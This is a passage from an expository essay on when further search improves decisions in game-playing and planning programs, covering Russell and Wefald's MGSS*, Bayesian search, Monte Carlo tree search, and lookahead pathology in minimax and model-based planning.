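| "It wins" | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73 | Sacrifice | 0.73 |
| "It loses" | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14 | Safe move | 0.5 |

Weighting each expected utility by the probability of the verdict gives

0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60.

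Without analysis the player expects 0.5, so the analysis is worth 0.10 before cost. If the time it takes is worth more than that, the player should make the safe move immediately. (The information ceiling for this analysis comes to about 0.15.)

Analysis improves the player's expected result only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If it is right with probability *a*, and *a* is at least 0.6, the player expects 0.2 + 0.5*a*. At 0.6 this is 0.5, which the player could already expect without the analysis. A player whose analysis is right 55% of the time learns something from it, but a favourable verdict would raise the chance of winning only to 0.45, so the safe move would still be better.

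The player could check the result with a second analysis, also right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent of the first's. After a first verdict of "it loses", the second analysis is worth nothing, and the player should stop. Even a contradicting verdict would only return the chance that the sacrifice wins to 0.4, and the player would still make the safe move. After "it wins", a contradicting verdict would also return the chance to 0.4, but the player would then switch from the sacrifice to the safe move. This happens with probability 0.36 and gains 0.1, so the second analysis is worth about 0.036, and the player should run it only if the utility lost by doing so is less than that.

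### Good's agitation

I. J. Good looked for a stopping rule that a chess program could apply separately to each line it was analysing. He defined the *agitation* of a position as the amount by which one expects a further unit of analysis to shift its value. He counted only the size of the shift, because a player who trusts their own analysis expects upward and downward shifts to cancel out.

Good weighted a position's agitation by the chance that the game would reach that position. Suppose another minute of analysis would shift the value of one position by 0.3 on average, but play has only a 2% chance of getting there. The product is 0.006. A calmer position with an agitation of 0.05 and a 50% chance of arising scores 0.025, so the minute is better used there. When the product is small for every position, the player can stop analysing and use the current estimates.

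Shannon advised searching until the position is quiet, meaning that its agitation is low. In Good's version, even an agitated position may not be worth searching further if the players are unlikely to choose the moves that lead to it.

But agitation measures how much analysis changes a position's estimated value, and analysis helps a player only if it could change the move. In the sacrifice example, the 80% analysis shifts the estimate by 0.29 on average. If the safe move were worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, that figure would stay the same, but the analysis would be useless, because even a favourable result would raise the sacrifice's estimated value only to 0.73. Rivest (1988) developed a search method with a similar aim to Good's and the same limitation, since it looks for the position whose further analysis would most affect the value at the top of the tree.

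### Russell and Wefald's formula

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tied the value of each search step to the choice of move. Let α be the estimated value of the move that looks best now. Consider a calculation about some other move, and let p(x) be the probability density of that move's estimated value once the calculation is done. The expected benefit is

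∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

If the new value ends up above α, the player switches moves and gains the difference; otherwise the player keeps the original choice and gains nothing. In the sacrifice example, α is 0.5 and the sacrifice rises to 0.73 with probability 0.44, so the formula gives 0.44 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10, as before. Calculating further about the move that already looks best is useful only if it might lower that move's value below the runner-up's.

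The formula treats the calculation as if it were the last one before the player moves. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption. It means the program doesn't have to evaluate every sequence of calculations that might follow.

They built an algorithm, MGSS*, on this formula. Its basic step is to *expand* a position at the edge of the tree, which means generating and evaluating the positions one ply deeper. MGSS* works as follows.

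1. Evaluate the legal moves and note the value α of the best one.
2. Discard every position at the edge of the tree whose value couldn't affect the choice of move.
3. For each remaining position, estimate the benefit of expanding it and subtract the cost of the time.
4. Expand the position with the highest net value, and pass the new scores up the tree by minimax.
5. Repeat until no expansion has a positive net value, then play the move that looks best.

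The program has to estimate p(x) because it hasn't done the calculation yet. For the board game Othello, Russell and Wefald recorded how much the scores of positions tended to change on expansion, and assumed a bell curve with the same mean and spread.

Discarding positions in the second step saves most of the work. Suppose White is considering a move to which Black has three replies, worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 to White. Black would choose the 0.3 reply. Finding that either of the others is better for White wouldn't change that choice, so only the 0.3 reply is worth examining. Even if that reply turned out to win for White, Black would switch to the 0.6 reply, so the move can't rise above 0.6. If White already has another move worth 0.65, the program can ignore every position that follows this move.

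### Othello results

Russell and Wefald compared MGSS* with alpha-beta, the standard search algorithm for chess programs. Alpha-beta returns the same move as a full minimax search to a fixed depth. Like MGSS*, it skips positions that can't affect the answer, but it searches all the others to the same depth, even when the result is unlikely to matter. When both programs used the same evaluation function, MGSS* beat alpha-beta soundly and expanded significantly fewer positions.

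*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell 2013, first published in 1990) gives detailed figures for an improved version, MGSS2. The original program had to generate all the replies to a position at once. MGSS2 generates them one at a time and can stop once it has examined enough of them, so it has to estimate how the rest might score. If each reply has a 10% chance of scoring below some level, ten replies have a 65% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9^10). A position with many unexamined replies is therefore probably worse than it looks for the player awaiting the reply.

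Russell played the programs against each other from randomly generated starting positions, each playing Black in turn. He set the penalty for using time so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent.

| Opponent | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

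Against the depth-6 search, MGSS2 did better while searching about one sixtieth as many nodes. The saving in nodes is much better established than any difference in playing strength. If two players were equally good, a given one would still score 6–2 or better about one time in seven, and Russell called the results preliminary.

Searching fewer nodes also doesn't necessarily take less time. Frank makes this point about MGSS* in *Rational partial state-graph search*. MGSS* had to do far more work at each node than alpha-beta does, and its running time grew faster than its tree. A sixtyfold saving in nodes could outweigh a lot of extra work per node, but node counts alone can't show whether it did.

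### Calculations that only matter together

Suppose Black has two defences to the sacrifice, and the sacrifice fails if either one holds. White thinks each has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the other. The sacrifice therefore works with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and White plans to make the safe move.

Suppose White analyses one defence. If it holds, the sacrifice fails. If it doesn't, the sacrifice must still beat the other defence, so its chance of winning rises only to 0.3, and the safe move is still better. White plays the safe move either way, so the single-step formula gives this analysis a value of zero. The same is true for the other defence, so a program that follows the formula plays the safe move without analysing either.

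Yet analysing both defences has a 9% chance of showing that the sacrifice wins, which would gain White half a point, so the two calculations together are worth 0.045 points. White needs the second calculation only if the first defence fails, which has a 30% chance. If each calculation costs *c*, the expected cost is therefore *c* + 0.3*c* = 1.3*c*, and the analysis is worth starting whenever *c* is below about 0.035.

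Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, and Frank considers it the most serious fault in MGSS*. In practice, the tree soon reaches a point where no single expansion can change the choice of move, so the program stops searching even if it has plenty of time. Tuisov distinguishes the one-step value of a calculation from its *dynamic* value, which includes whatever the player could do afterwards. In the example, analysing either defence has a one-step value of zero and a dynamic value of 0.045 before costs.

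According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the assumption leads to the best decisions when each further calculation helps less than the one before, and to too little thought when that condition fails. The repeated 80% analysis satisfies this condition, since the first check was worth 0.10 and the next was worth far less. The two defences violate it, as does the paper's own example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not give the manager enough evidence to safely leave a city alone, but two or more could.

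### Baum and Smith's Bayesian search

Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, start from the view that search is meant to protect a player from errors in the evaluation function. The standard method searches as deep as time allows, then treats the scores at the edge of the tree as exact. MGSS* expanded the tree more selectively but ended with the same kind of minimax calculation.

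Baum and Smith's search gives each position at the edge of the search tree a probability for each value it might have after further search. According to Frank, they proposed to find these probabilities for chess by sorting positions into types, playing many games with an ordinary search, and recording how much the score of each type changed when the program looked deeper. In effect, they would measure Good's agitation but keep the whole distribution instead of the average.

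This changes how the program values positions higher in the tree. Suppose White will later have two ways to continue an attack. Each looks worth 0.5 now, but by the time White has to choose, analysis will have shown each to be worth either 1 or 0, independently and with equal probability. Minimax scores the position at 0.5, the larger of the two present estimates, because it doesn't account for what White will learn before choosing. The position is really worth 0.75, since White will lose only if both continuations fail, which has a probability of 0.25.

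An earlier paper, Baum's *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players*, found that minimax is about right near the top of the tree, but a formula closer to multiplying probabilities, as in the calculation above, is more accurate near the bottom. This fits the example, since a player will have time for much more analysis before the game reaches a distant position. In experiments with the board game Kalah, Baum's formula combining the two rules did better than either alone.

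Baum and Smith also replaced the single-step assumption. They first estimate what it would be worth to know the true value of every position at the edge of the tree. They then prefer to expand the positions that would change this figure most, in either direction. With the two defences, full knowledge is worth 0.045. If White analyses one defence and it holds, the figure drops to zero. If it fails, the figure rises to 0.15, because there is now a 30% chance of gaining half a point. The expected change is

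0.7 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.105 = 0.063,

so this program would look at the defences where MGSS* would stop. The reasoning is that a calculation can be useful because it shows whether more calculation is worthwhile.

Recalculating all these figures after every expansion would take too long. Baum and Smith instead expand a fixed fraction of the positions at the edge of the tree in one "gulp" and then update the tree. They estimate that for chess this takes 2.2 times as long as just evaluating the finished tree. Expanding in gulps also makes the search less focused. If one long forced line decides the game, the program spends effort on other positions at every step along it, though Frank still expects it to follow the line further than alpha-beta would.

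This method takes shortcuts too, assuming that expanding a position reveals its exact value and that the importance of a group of expansions is the sum of their separate importances. Baum and Smith proved that the second assumption can't be true in general. They argue that such errors are tolerable here because they affect where the program searches and so waste time, whereas errors in the final evaluation lead to bad moves. Frank preferred their approach to MGSS* in almost every respect. The strongest chess, checkers and Othello programs of the 1990s nevertheless used alpha-beta.

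### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a move from simulated games. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, describe the usual procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. Follow a rule down the existing tree until reaching a position with a move that the tree doesn't yet include.
2. Add the position after that move.
3. Play on from there with a fast method, often random moves, to the end of the game or for a fixed number of moves.
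4. Use the result to update the average score of every move on the path.

The tree grows unevenly, since the program spends more simulations where the results look good. The best-known rule for choosing a path is UCT. At each position it picks the move with the highest

average result + *c* × √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried this move there, and *c* is a constant that programmers set by experiment. The term with the square root is a bonus for moves that the program has neglected. Take *c* = 1 and N = 100. A move with 90 tries and an average of 0.55 scores 0.87. A move with 10 tries and an average of 0.45 scores 1.41, so the program tries that one next.

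UCT comes from a problem about slot machines, in which every pull of a bad machine costs the gambler money. Because a simulated game uses only time, Sezener and Dayan point out that a program has no reason to avoid bad results in simulation, and that doing so can delay the discovery that a neglected move is good. Earlier researchers had changed UCT to choose simulations at the top of the tree by their one-step value, and this small change improved its results significantly.

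Sezener and Dayan wanted to go beyond one step. They imagine two rooms, one with two closed boxes and the other with five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money drawn from the same distribution. You choose a room and then keep one box from it. If you have to pick the box blindly, the rooms are equally good. If you can look inside all the boxes in your room before picking, you should choose the room with five. If each box is equally likely to hold $100 or nothing, a blind pick is worth $50 on average in either room, but the best of two boxes is worth $75 on average and the best of five about $97.

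A move's *static* value assumes that the player will do no more thinking after making it. Its *dynamic* value assumes that the player will resolve all remaining uncertainty later. For a player who will do a limited amount of further thinking, the move's value lies between the two. This is the same correction to minimax that Baum and Smith made, in a form that suits simulation. Sezener and Dayan's programs choose the simulation that should most raise the value of the best available move. The programs outperformed several standard versions of Monte Carlo tree search. Sezener and Dayan also prove that, under certain assumptions, the programs' choices approach the best move as the number of simulations grows.

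Tuisov connects UCT directly to the value of computation. He starts with the exact one-step value of a simulation for the choice of move, then makes two approximations. He replaces the effect on the actual move with the effect on the choice at each position along the path, and he replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic guess at how good each option might be. The result is the UCT rule. These approximations leave out the size of the gap between the leading moves and the chance that a discovery deep in the tree will affect the choice of move, both of which Russell and Wefald set out to measure.

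### The regress of metareasoning

Estimating the value of a calculation is also a calculation. If a player should calculate only when it is worthwhile, they should apparently first work out whether the estimate is worth making. That is another calculation, whose value they would have to estimate first, and so on forever. Researchers call thinking about what to think about *metareasoning*, and because of this regress, it seems that nobody can do it rationally.

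The objection holds for perfect metareasoning. Tuisov gives equations for the best possible sequence of calculations and notes that solving them is generally as hard as the search problem they are meant to control. Sezener and Dayan considered having their program search through sequences of future calculations, but rejected the idea because it would add another level of metareasoning and require more computation.

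A bounded player can still benefit from a rule that nobody has shown to be the best, as long as the rule saves more time than it takes. Some rules take little time to apply. UCT needs only a few counts and averages for each move, and MGSS2 looks up many of its probability distributions in tables that Russell calculated beforehand. Anyone can measure a rule's effect by timing a program with and without it. The same test could check Frank's complaint that MGSS* saved nodes but perhaps not time, which is a version of the regress objection.

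Players and programmers can also do most of the metareasoning in advance. Horvitz and colleagues proposed studying offline how a problem-solving method behaves on the kinds of problems it is likely to be used on, then using the findings to guide quick decisions about thinking. One long study can serve thousands of these decisions. A chess player does the same when they review old games and conclude that long thinks in the opening rarely helped.

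*Learning to select computations* tests a method of this kind. Before costs, the value of starting to think lies between the value of one calculation (0.10 in the sacrifice example) and the value of perfect information (0.20). The program estimates this value with a weighted mixture of quantities like these, then subtracts an estimated cost for later calculations. It learns the weights by trying different ones on practice problems, and afterwards it only has to work out the mixture.

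One test was to choose among several options with unknown chances of success, when every trial carried a penalty and only the final choice earned a reward. The learned rule achieved 99.1% of the best possible score and clearly beat both the single-step rule and a policy of always thinking as long as possible. It also did well on problems about when to stop thinking and how to plan several steps ahead. In the tornado problem, the rule was still useful after accounting for the time spent on metareasoning itself.

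Most of these problems were small enough for the researchers to calculate the perfect answer for comparison, which nobody can do for chess. A learned rule may also go wrong in positions unlike those it was learned from. Somebody still has to decide how long the training should last, usually without calculating whether it is worthwhile. The paper cites evidence that people similarly learn from experience which kinds of thinking tend to help, instead of working it out each time.

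## When does looking further ahead make decisions worse?

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which deeper minimax search consistently leads to worse moves, even when the player has time to spare and the evaluation function is fairly accurate. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. Nau wrote in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983) that, until then, almost everyone had agreed that deeper search would improve decisions, as it did in chess and checkers.

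### How one ply changes an error

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) derives the effect for a simple game. Every position is either won or lost, and the player to move always has two moves. The evaluation function mislabels each position independently with probability *e*, which is at most one half.

Suppose White is to move. The program could label the position directly and be wrong with probability *e*. Instead it looks one ply ahead, labels the two positions that White can reach, and calls the present position a win if at least one of those labels is a win. Its chance of error now depends on the position:

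- If both moves win, the program goes wrong only if both labels are wrong, which has probability *e*².
- If one move wins, the program goes wrong only if it mislabels the winning move and labels the losing move correctly. This has probability *e*(1 − *e*). (If both labels are wrong, it still calls the position a win, but for the wrong reason.)
- If both moves lose, a single wrong label is enough to make the position look won. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *e*)².

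With *e* = 0.1, these come to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.19. Looking ahead reduces the error when White has a winning move and nearly doubles it when White has none. Minimax chooses the move with the best score, so in a lost position it picks any move the evaluation function has overrated.

Every game that either side can win contains such lost positions. Without them, the player to move could lose only by passing up a winning move. Zuckerman and colleagues therefore expect every interesting game to have some positions where searching an extra ply makes the decision worse.

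Searching another ply can reduce the error. Suppose both of White's moves lose, and Black has two winning replies to each. A search that reaches those replies misjudges each of White's moves with probability 0.01, so it misjudges White's position with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If Black has only one winning reply to each move, the probability of misjudging the position is 1 − 0.91², or about 0.17, which is still worse than not searching.

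A wrong value does harm only if it changes the move. Suppose White has one winning move and one losing move, plays the one with the better label, and tosses a coin if they tie. If the program mislabels the winning move with probability *a* and the losing move with probability *b*, White chooses wrongly with probability (*a* + *b*)/2. The table below shows the chances of a correct choice when *e* = 0.1, calculated by applying the error formulas once for each extra ply. A "won position" is one that the player to move can win.

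| Depth of search in plies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each later won position has one winning move | 90% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Each later won position has two winning moves | 90% | 90% | 97% | 96% | 99.7% |

The evaluation function is equally accurate in both rows. Each extra ply of search makes the choice worse when later play is unforgiving, but deeper search soon makes the choice almost perfect when later play is forgiving.

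### Why deep search can make every move look the same

Nau proved a more general result for games with many moves per position. It applies if the evaluation function gives every position at least some fixed chance, *c*, of receiving the highest possible score, and if the scores of other positions at the same depth never reduce a position's chance of the top score by more than some fixed factor, *p*. If *c*/*p* is above a certain threshold, the probability that all the player's moves tie approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. When they tie, the player has to pick one at random.

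Suppose every position has five moves, and each position at the edge of the search, where White has just moved, has an independent 30% chance of the top score for White. One ply earlier, White chooses among five of these positions, and the chance that at least one has the top score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. One ply before that, Black chooses among five positions, so White gets the top score only if all five have it, and the chance of that is 0.83⁵, or 40%. Two plies of minimax therefore raise the chance from 30% to 40%. Another two raise it to 66%, and two more to 98%, so White's moves will probably all have the top score.

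The threshold is 0.382 for two moves per position and about 0.245 for five. It falls toward zero as the number of moves per position grows, so any positive *c*/*p* exceeds it if there are enough moves.

### P-games and N-games

Nau tested the idea on two families of games in which players cut up a board. Each square holds 1 or −1. One player cuts the board vertically into equal strips and keeps one. The other cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece, and they continue until a single square is left. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. The evaluation function is the proportion of the remaining squares that favour the player who has just moved.

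The families differ in how Nau filled the board. In P-games, invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each square gets its number at random, independently of the others. In N-games, each possible move gets 1 or −1 at random, and a square holds a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Two squares that stay on the same piece of board until late in the game share most of those moves, so they usually hold the same number. The strength of a position in an N-game therefore changes gradually.

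For each setting, Nau generated 3,200 positions with at least one winning move and one losing move. He recorded how often minimax scored a winning move above a losing one, and counted half of the ties as correct. A coin toss would score 0.5. These are the results with five moves per position and seven moves left in the game:

| Search depth | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
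| 2 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the P-games, increasing the search depth from 1 to 5 removes more than half of the program's small advantage over a coin toss. At depth 6, the search gets within one move of the end, and every choice is correct. Searching deeper makes decisions worse in these games when the search still stops too far from the end.

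When each position offers fewer moves, searching deeper makes decisions worse only in games with more moves left. In P-games with two moves per position and seven moves left, the proportion of correct choices rises from 0.762 at depth 1 to 0.811 at depth 5. With thirteen moves left, it falls from 0.616 at depth 1 to 0.574 at depth 8.

Neither family satisfies all the conditions of Nau's theorem, since the evaluation function can't give its top score to a lost position. Of the two, only P-games satisfy the condition of weak dependence. Nau took this as support for his conjecture that pathology is less likely when neighbouring positions have similar strengths, as they usually do in chess. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later measured how much pathology occurs in chess endgames, kalah and the 8-puzzle.

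### Pathology without an opponent

A character in a computer game often has only a few milliseconds to find its way across a map, too little time to plan the whole route. It can instead examine every square within *d* moves and estimate the remaining distance from each square at the edge of that area. It then walks to the edge square with the lowest estimated total distance and searches again. A common estimate is the length of the shortest path if there were no obstacles. The character raises this estimate wherever it proves too low, which eventually gets it around obstacles it can't see past.

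In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko tested this method on 1,000 problems, using five maps from a commercial role-playing game, and ran each problem with search depths from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the route longer, which is a lenient definition of pathology. In 82% of the problems, three or fewer of the increases lengthened the route.

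Luštrek and Bulitko put the character on each square and looked only at its first move. Just 3.9% of squares had a depth at which searching one step further turned a correct move into a wrong one. Much of the harm from searching further came from how the character used its searches rather than from the squares themselves.

One cause is that the character commits to *d* moves after a search of depth *d*, so a character that looks further also searches less often. When Luštrek and Bulitko made it search after every move instead, the share of problems with a setback fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. For depths above 1, its routes also became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter, but it examined roughly *d* times as many squares per move.

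Learning is another cause. A character that looks only a short way ahead keeps returning to the same area, so it corrects its estimates there more often and plays better than its search depth would suggest. When the researchers counted wrong moves instead of measuring route lengths, 93.7% of problems had a setback. The share fell to 70.4% when they used the uncorrected estimates to choose the moves they counted.

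The third cause resembles the error in minimax. An estimate that ignores obstacles is never too high, and the character heads for the square with the lowest total. A square can have a low total because it is close to the goal or because its estimate is far too low. A deeper search compares more squares, so it is more likely to find a badly underestimated one. Luštrek and Bulitko tried estimates that were too high by the same amounts. The share of problems with setbacks fell only to 86.2%, and problems with four or more setbacks became more common, but routes were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. No real program could use these estimates, because calculating them requires the true distances.

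### Pathology without minimax

Monte Carlo tree search averages results instead of taking the best or worst score at each position. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* whether its best-known version, UCT, can also make worse decisions with more search.

They designed games with an adjustable *critical rate*. In a position that the player to move can win, one move always wins, and each of the others loses with a probability equal to the critical rate. When the rate is 0, every move from such a position wins, and when it is 1, only one does. Both players face the same rate, so the games don't favour either side.

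The evaluation scores came from real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan took about 100,000 chess positions at a time, classified each as won or lost using a 20-ply search by Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, and recorded the score Stockfish gave each one without any search. They then gave each position in the artificial games a random score from the won or lost group, whichever matched its true value.

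For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, 50 plies deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They compared how often UCT chose a correct first move at each budget with how often it did so after 10 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices for every number of moves per position, every evaluation function and every exploration constant they tried. At a rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, which makes the program spread its simulations more evenly. At a rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

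They also proved that pathology can occur even when every evaluation is exact. With a critical rate of 1 and a budget of *N* positions, it occurs whenever the exploration constant is at least √(*N*³ / (2 ln *N*)). With a constant that large, the program examines the tree level by level and averages all the evaluations. In a game with two moves per position, all positions one ply after White's winning move are won for White, compared with half of those one ply after the losing move. The difference halves with each further ply. Six plies after the move, the figures are 34.4% and 32.8%, so the averages barely distinguish the two moves.

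For a budget of 1,000 positions, the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 8,500, which nobody would choose. But Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw pathology at much lower constants. They found little sign of pathology when they ran UCT on P-games, which have to be small because the program must store the whole board.

To see whether chess resembles their games, they estimated critical rates for about 20,000 chess positions at a time. Of these, 40–50% had a rate above 0.9. This may overstate the critical rates in chess, because they treated every position as won or lost according to the sign of Stockfish's score. A move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as a losing move, even if both positions are draws. They left open whether UCT ever behaves pathologically in a real game.

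### Keeping track of error

The earliest remedy was to replace minimax. Pearl suggested treating the scores as independent probabilities of winning and combining them by multiplication, which gives the attack with two continuations a value of 0.75 instead of minimax's 0.5.

Nau tested this rule on games with two moves per position. In P-games with thirteen moves left, it led to the correct move 63.8% of the time at depth 8, compared with 57.4% for minimax. Its accuracy no longer fell as the search deepened, apart from small variations in the simulation. In N-games, where minimax already worked well, the two methods performed almost equally well.

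The improvement led to surprisingly few extra wins. Nau had the methods play each other in 3,200 P-games at each search depth, and the multiplication rule never won more than about 55% of them. The rule was clearly better only at some stages of the game, and a player who gains an advantage through one good decision can lose it through a later mistake.

Zuckerman and colleagues kept minimax but added a record of how reliable each score is. Their method, error-minimizing minimax, does the following at each position:

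1. Label the position directly and note the probability that the label is wrong.
2. Search below the position, and use the formulas for *e*², *e*(1 − *e*) and 1 − (1 − *e*)² to calculate the probability that the result of the search is wrong.
3. Pass up whichever label has the lower probability of error, together with that probability.

In their example, White has two moves and the evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time. Both of Black's replies to the first move look like wins for White. The search result for that move would be wrong 19% of the time, so the program keeps the direct label, which is wrong only 10% of the time. After the second move, one reply looks good for Black and the other doesn't. The search result for this move is wrong 9% of the time, so the program uses it. White's position looks won because of the first move. This is wrong only if the program has misjudged the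 first move and is right about the second, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would have used the search results for both moves and been wrong 0.19 × 0.91 = 17.29% of the time.

The researchers tested the new method on 5,000 P-games with two moves per position and an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. When they used a count of winning squares instead, minimax lost about 10% of its accuracy by searching three moves deeper, while the new method lost none. On N-games, the new method was about as good as minimax. In kalah, it won more games than minimax at every depth tested, with 10,000 random games per depth. However, the kalah tests used simplified rules and an error rate that the researchers chose by trial and error.

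The method assumes independent errors, but a real evaluation function that is wrong about a position will probably be wrong about the positions that follow it too. The method is also incompatible with alpha-beta, because it needs the errors of positions that alpha-beta would skip. A program using it would therefore search less deeply in the same time. The comparisons with minimax did not reflect this disadvantage, because both methods searched to the same depth.

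A better evaluation function can also cure pathology. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) changed the evaluation function for Pearl's board-cutting game so that it detected some forced wins. If every square in a row holds a 1, for example, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row and win. The original function only counted the 1s, so it could give a higher score to a board with more 1s in useless places. Abramson played 100 random games at each search depth, and the new function removed the pathology in every setting where the original had shown it. Even where the original function wasn't pathological, a player searching almost to the end won 66 games out of 100 with it and 90 with the new one.

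### Planning with a wrong model

All these programs know exactly which position follows each move. A robot or a business usually doesn't know exactly what its actions will do, so it has to plan with a model, and its errors add up with each step. If a model is right about each step 95% of the time, it gets a six-step sequence entirely right 74% of the time and a twenty-step sequence only 36% of the time.

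*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies how far ahead an agent should plan when it has estimated its model from limited data. A discount factor γ sets the planning horizon by multiplying a reward's value by γ for each step of delay. The horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to 100.

A longer horizon increases the number of policies that could be best, depending on how the world works. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so an agent that knows the rewards has just one candidate (barring ties). As γ approaches 1, almost every policy is a candidate. An agent with little data is then likely to choose a policy that looks best only because of chance patterns in the data, a mistake called overfitting.

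Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much the agent can lose. Let γ* be the discount factor that really applies, R the largest possible reward, and *n* the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and Π the number of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2*n*).

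The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from relying on the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate horizon is usually best, and more data makes the best horizon longer. The formula is too loose to find that horizon in practice. With γ* = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and 50 observations of each action, it allows a loss of more than 100R, which is more than any policy could lose.

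Experiments showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and let the agent observe each action between 2 and 20 times in each state. As the planning horizon grew, the agent's plans kept improving when judged by its own model, but in the real problem they improved and then got worse. With more data, the agent could plan further ahead before its plans got worse.

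Later work refined this result. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't fully observe its situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state by learning how much error the model accumulates around that state. This is similar to error-minimizing minimax, which stops relying on search wherever a direct estimate is more reliable.

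Learned models of physical tasks show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varies only the planning horizon of a trained system and measures its performance on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal horizon of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

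A planner can fail on distant goals even when its model is good. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained models on a navigation task, and the one with the most accurate next-step predictions was the worst at planning for distant goals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces a similar failure to the rule for scoring the states that the planner imagined. With the published rule, success fell from 94% for nearby goals to 26% for distant ones. With a rule that scored states by how reachable the goal was from them, the same model succeeded 98% of the time in both cases. But errors in the model can also cause errors in the scoring. On a model whose predictions drifted into states unlike any the new rule had learned from, that rule did worse than a simpler one, 34% against 70%.

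Chess players don't have this problem with the rules, which determine exactly what position each move leads to. With an exact model, as Jiang and colleagues note, planning less far ahead can save time but can't improve the plan. But players can misjudge how an opponent will reply. Suppose White sets a trap that works only if Black makes five natural but mistaken replies in a row. If White thinks each has a 90% chance, White will expect the trap to work 59% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, it will work only 17% of the time.

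Minimax avoids this kind of error by evaluating each move against the opponent's best reply. If its values are exact, the player gets at least the computed result against any opponent, and misjudging the opponent can only make the player miss a chance to win more.

### Why this doesn't contradict Good

Good's theorem implies that free analysis can't lower a player's expected utility, but in P-games such analysis makes the player's decisions worse. The theorem assumes that the player updates coherently and so has good reason to trust the later estimates. Minimax doesn't update coherently, because it treats estimates as exact values. Abramson points out that the standard procedure "minimaxes estimated values", which generally gives a different result from estimating a position's minimax value.

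In the unforgiving version of the two-move game, White chose correctly 90% of the time with a one-ply search and 86% with a two-ply search. The second ply gave White four new labels, one for each position after Black's replies, but minimax discarded the two labels from the first ply. A player who kept all six and combined them by the laws of probability would choose correctly about 97% of the time.

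Suppose the evaluation function labels one of White's moves a win. It then labels the position after one of Black's two replies a win for White and the position after the other a loss, so minimax scores the move as a loss. If the move really wins, both replies leave White winning, and the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. If it really loses, exactly one reply wins for Black, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082. If White first thought the move was equally likely to win or lose, the chance that it wins is now 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.082), or about 66%.

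This calculation assumes that errors about different positions are independent. If the evaluation function tends to repeat its mistakes, the extra labels help less. But they can't harm a player who knows how reliable they are, because that player can ignore them and still choose correctly 90% of the time.

The other failures have similar explanations. An agent that adopts the best policy for its estimated model treats that model as exact, when it should allow for other models that fit the data. With a very high exploration constant, UCT's averages include positions that good play would never reach, so the averages are misleading even when the value of each position is exact.

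Combining six labels correctly is easy, but a chess program would have to combine evaluations of millions of positions, with errors that depend on each other in unknown ways, leaving less time to search. Minimax is a faster substitute, but it works well only in games where its errors tend to cancel out or shrink as the search gets deeper.

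## Why does deeper search usually help in chess?

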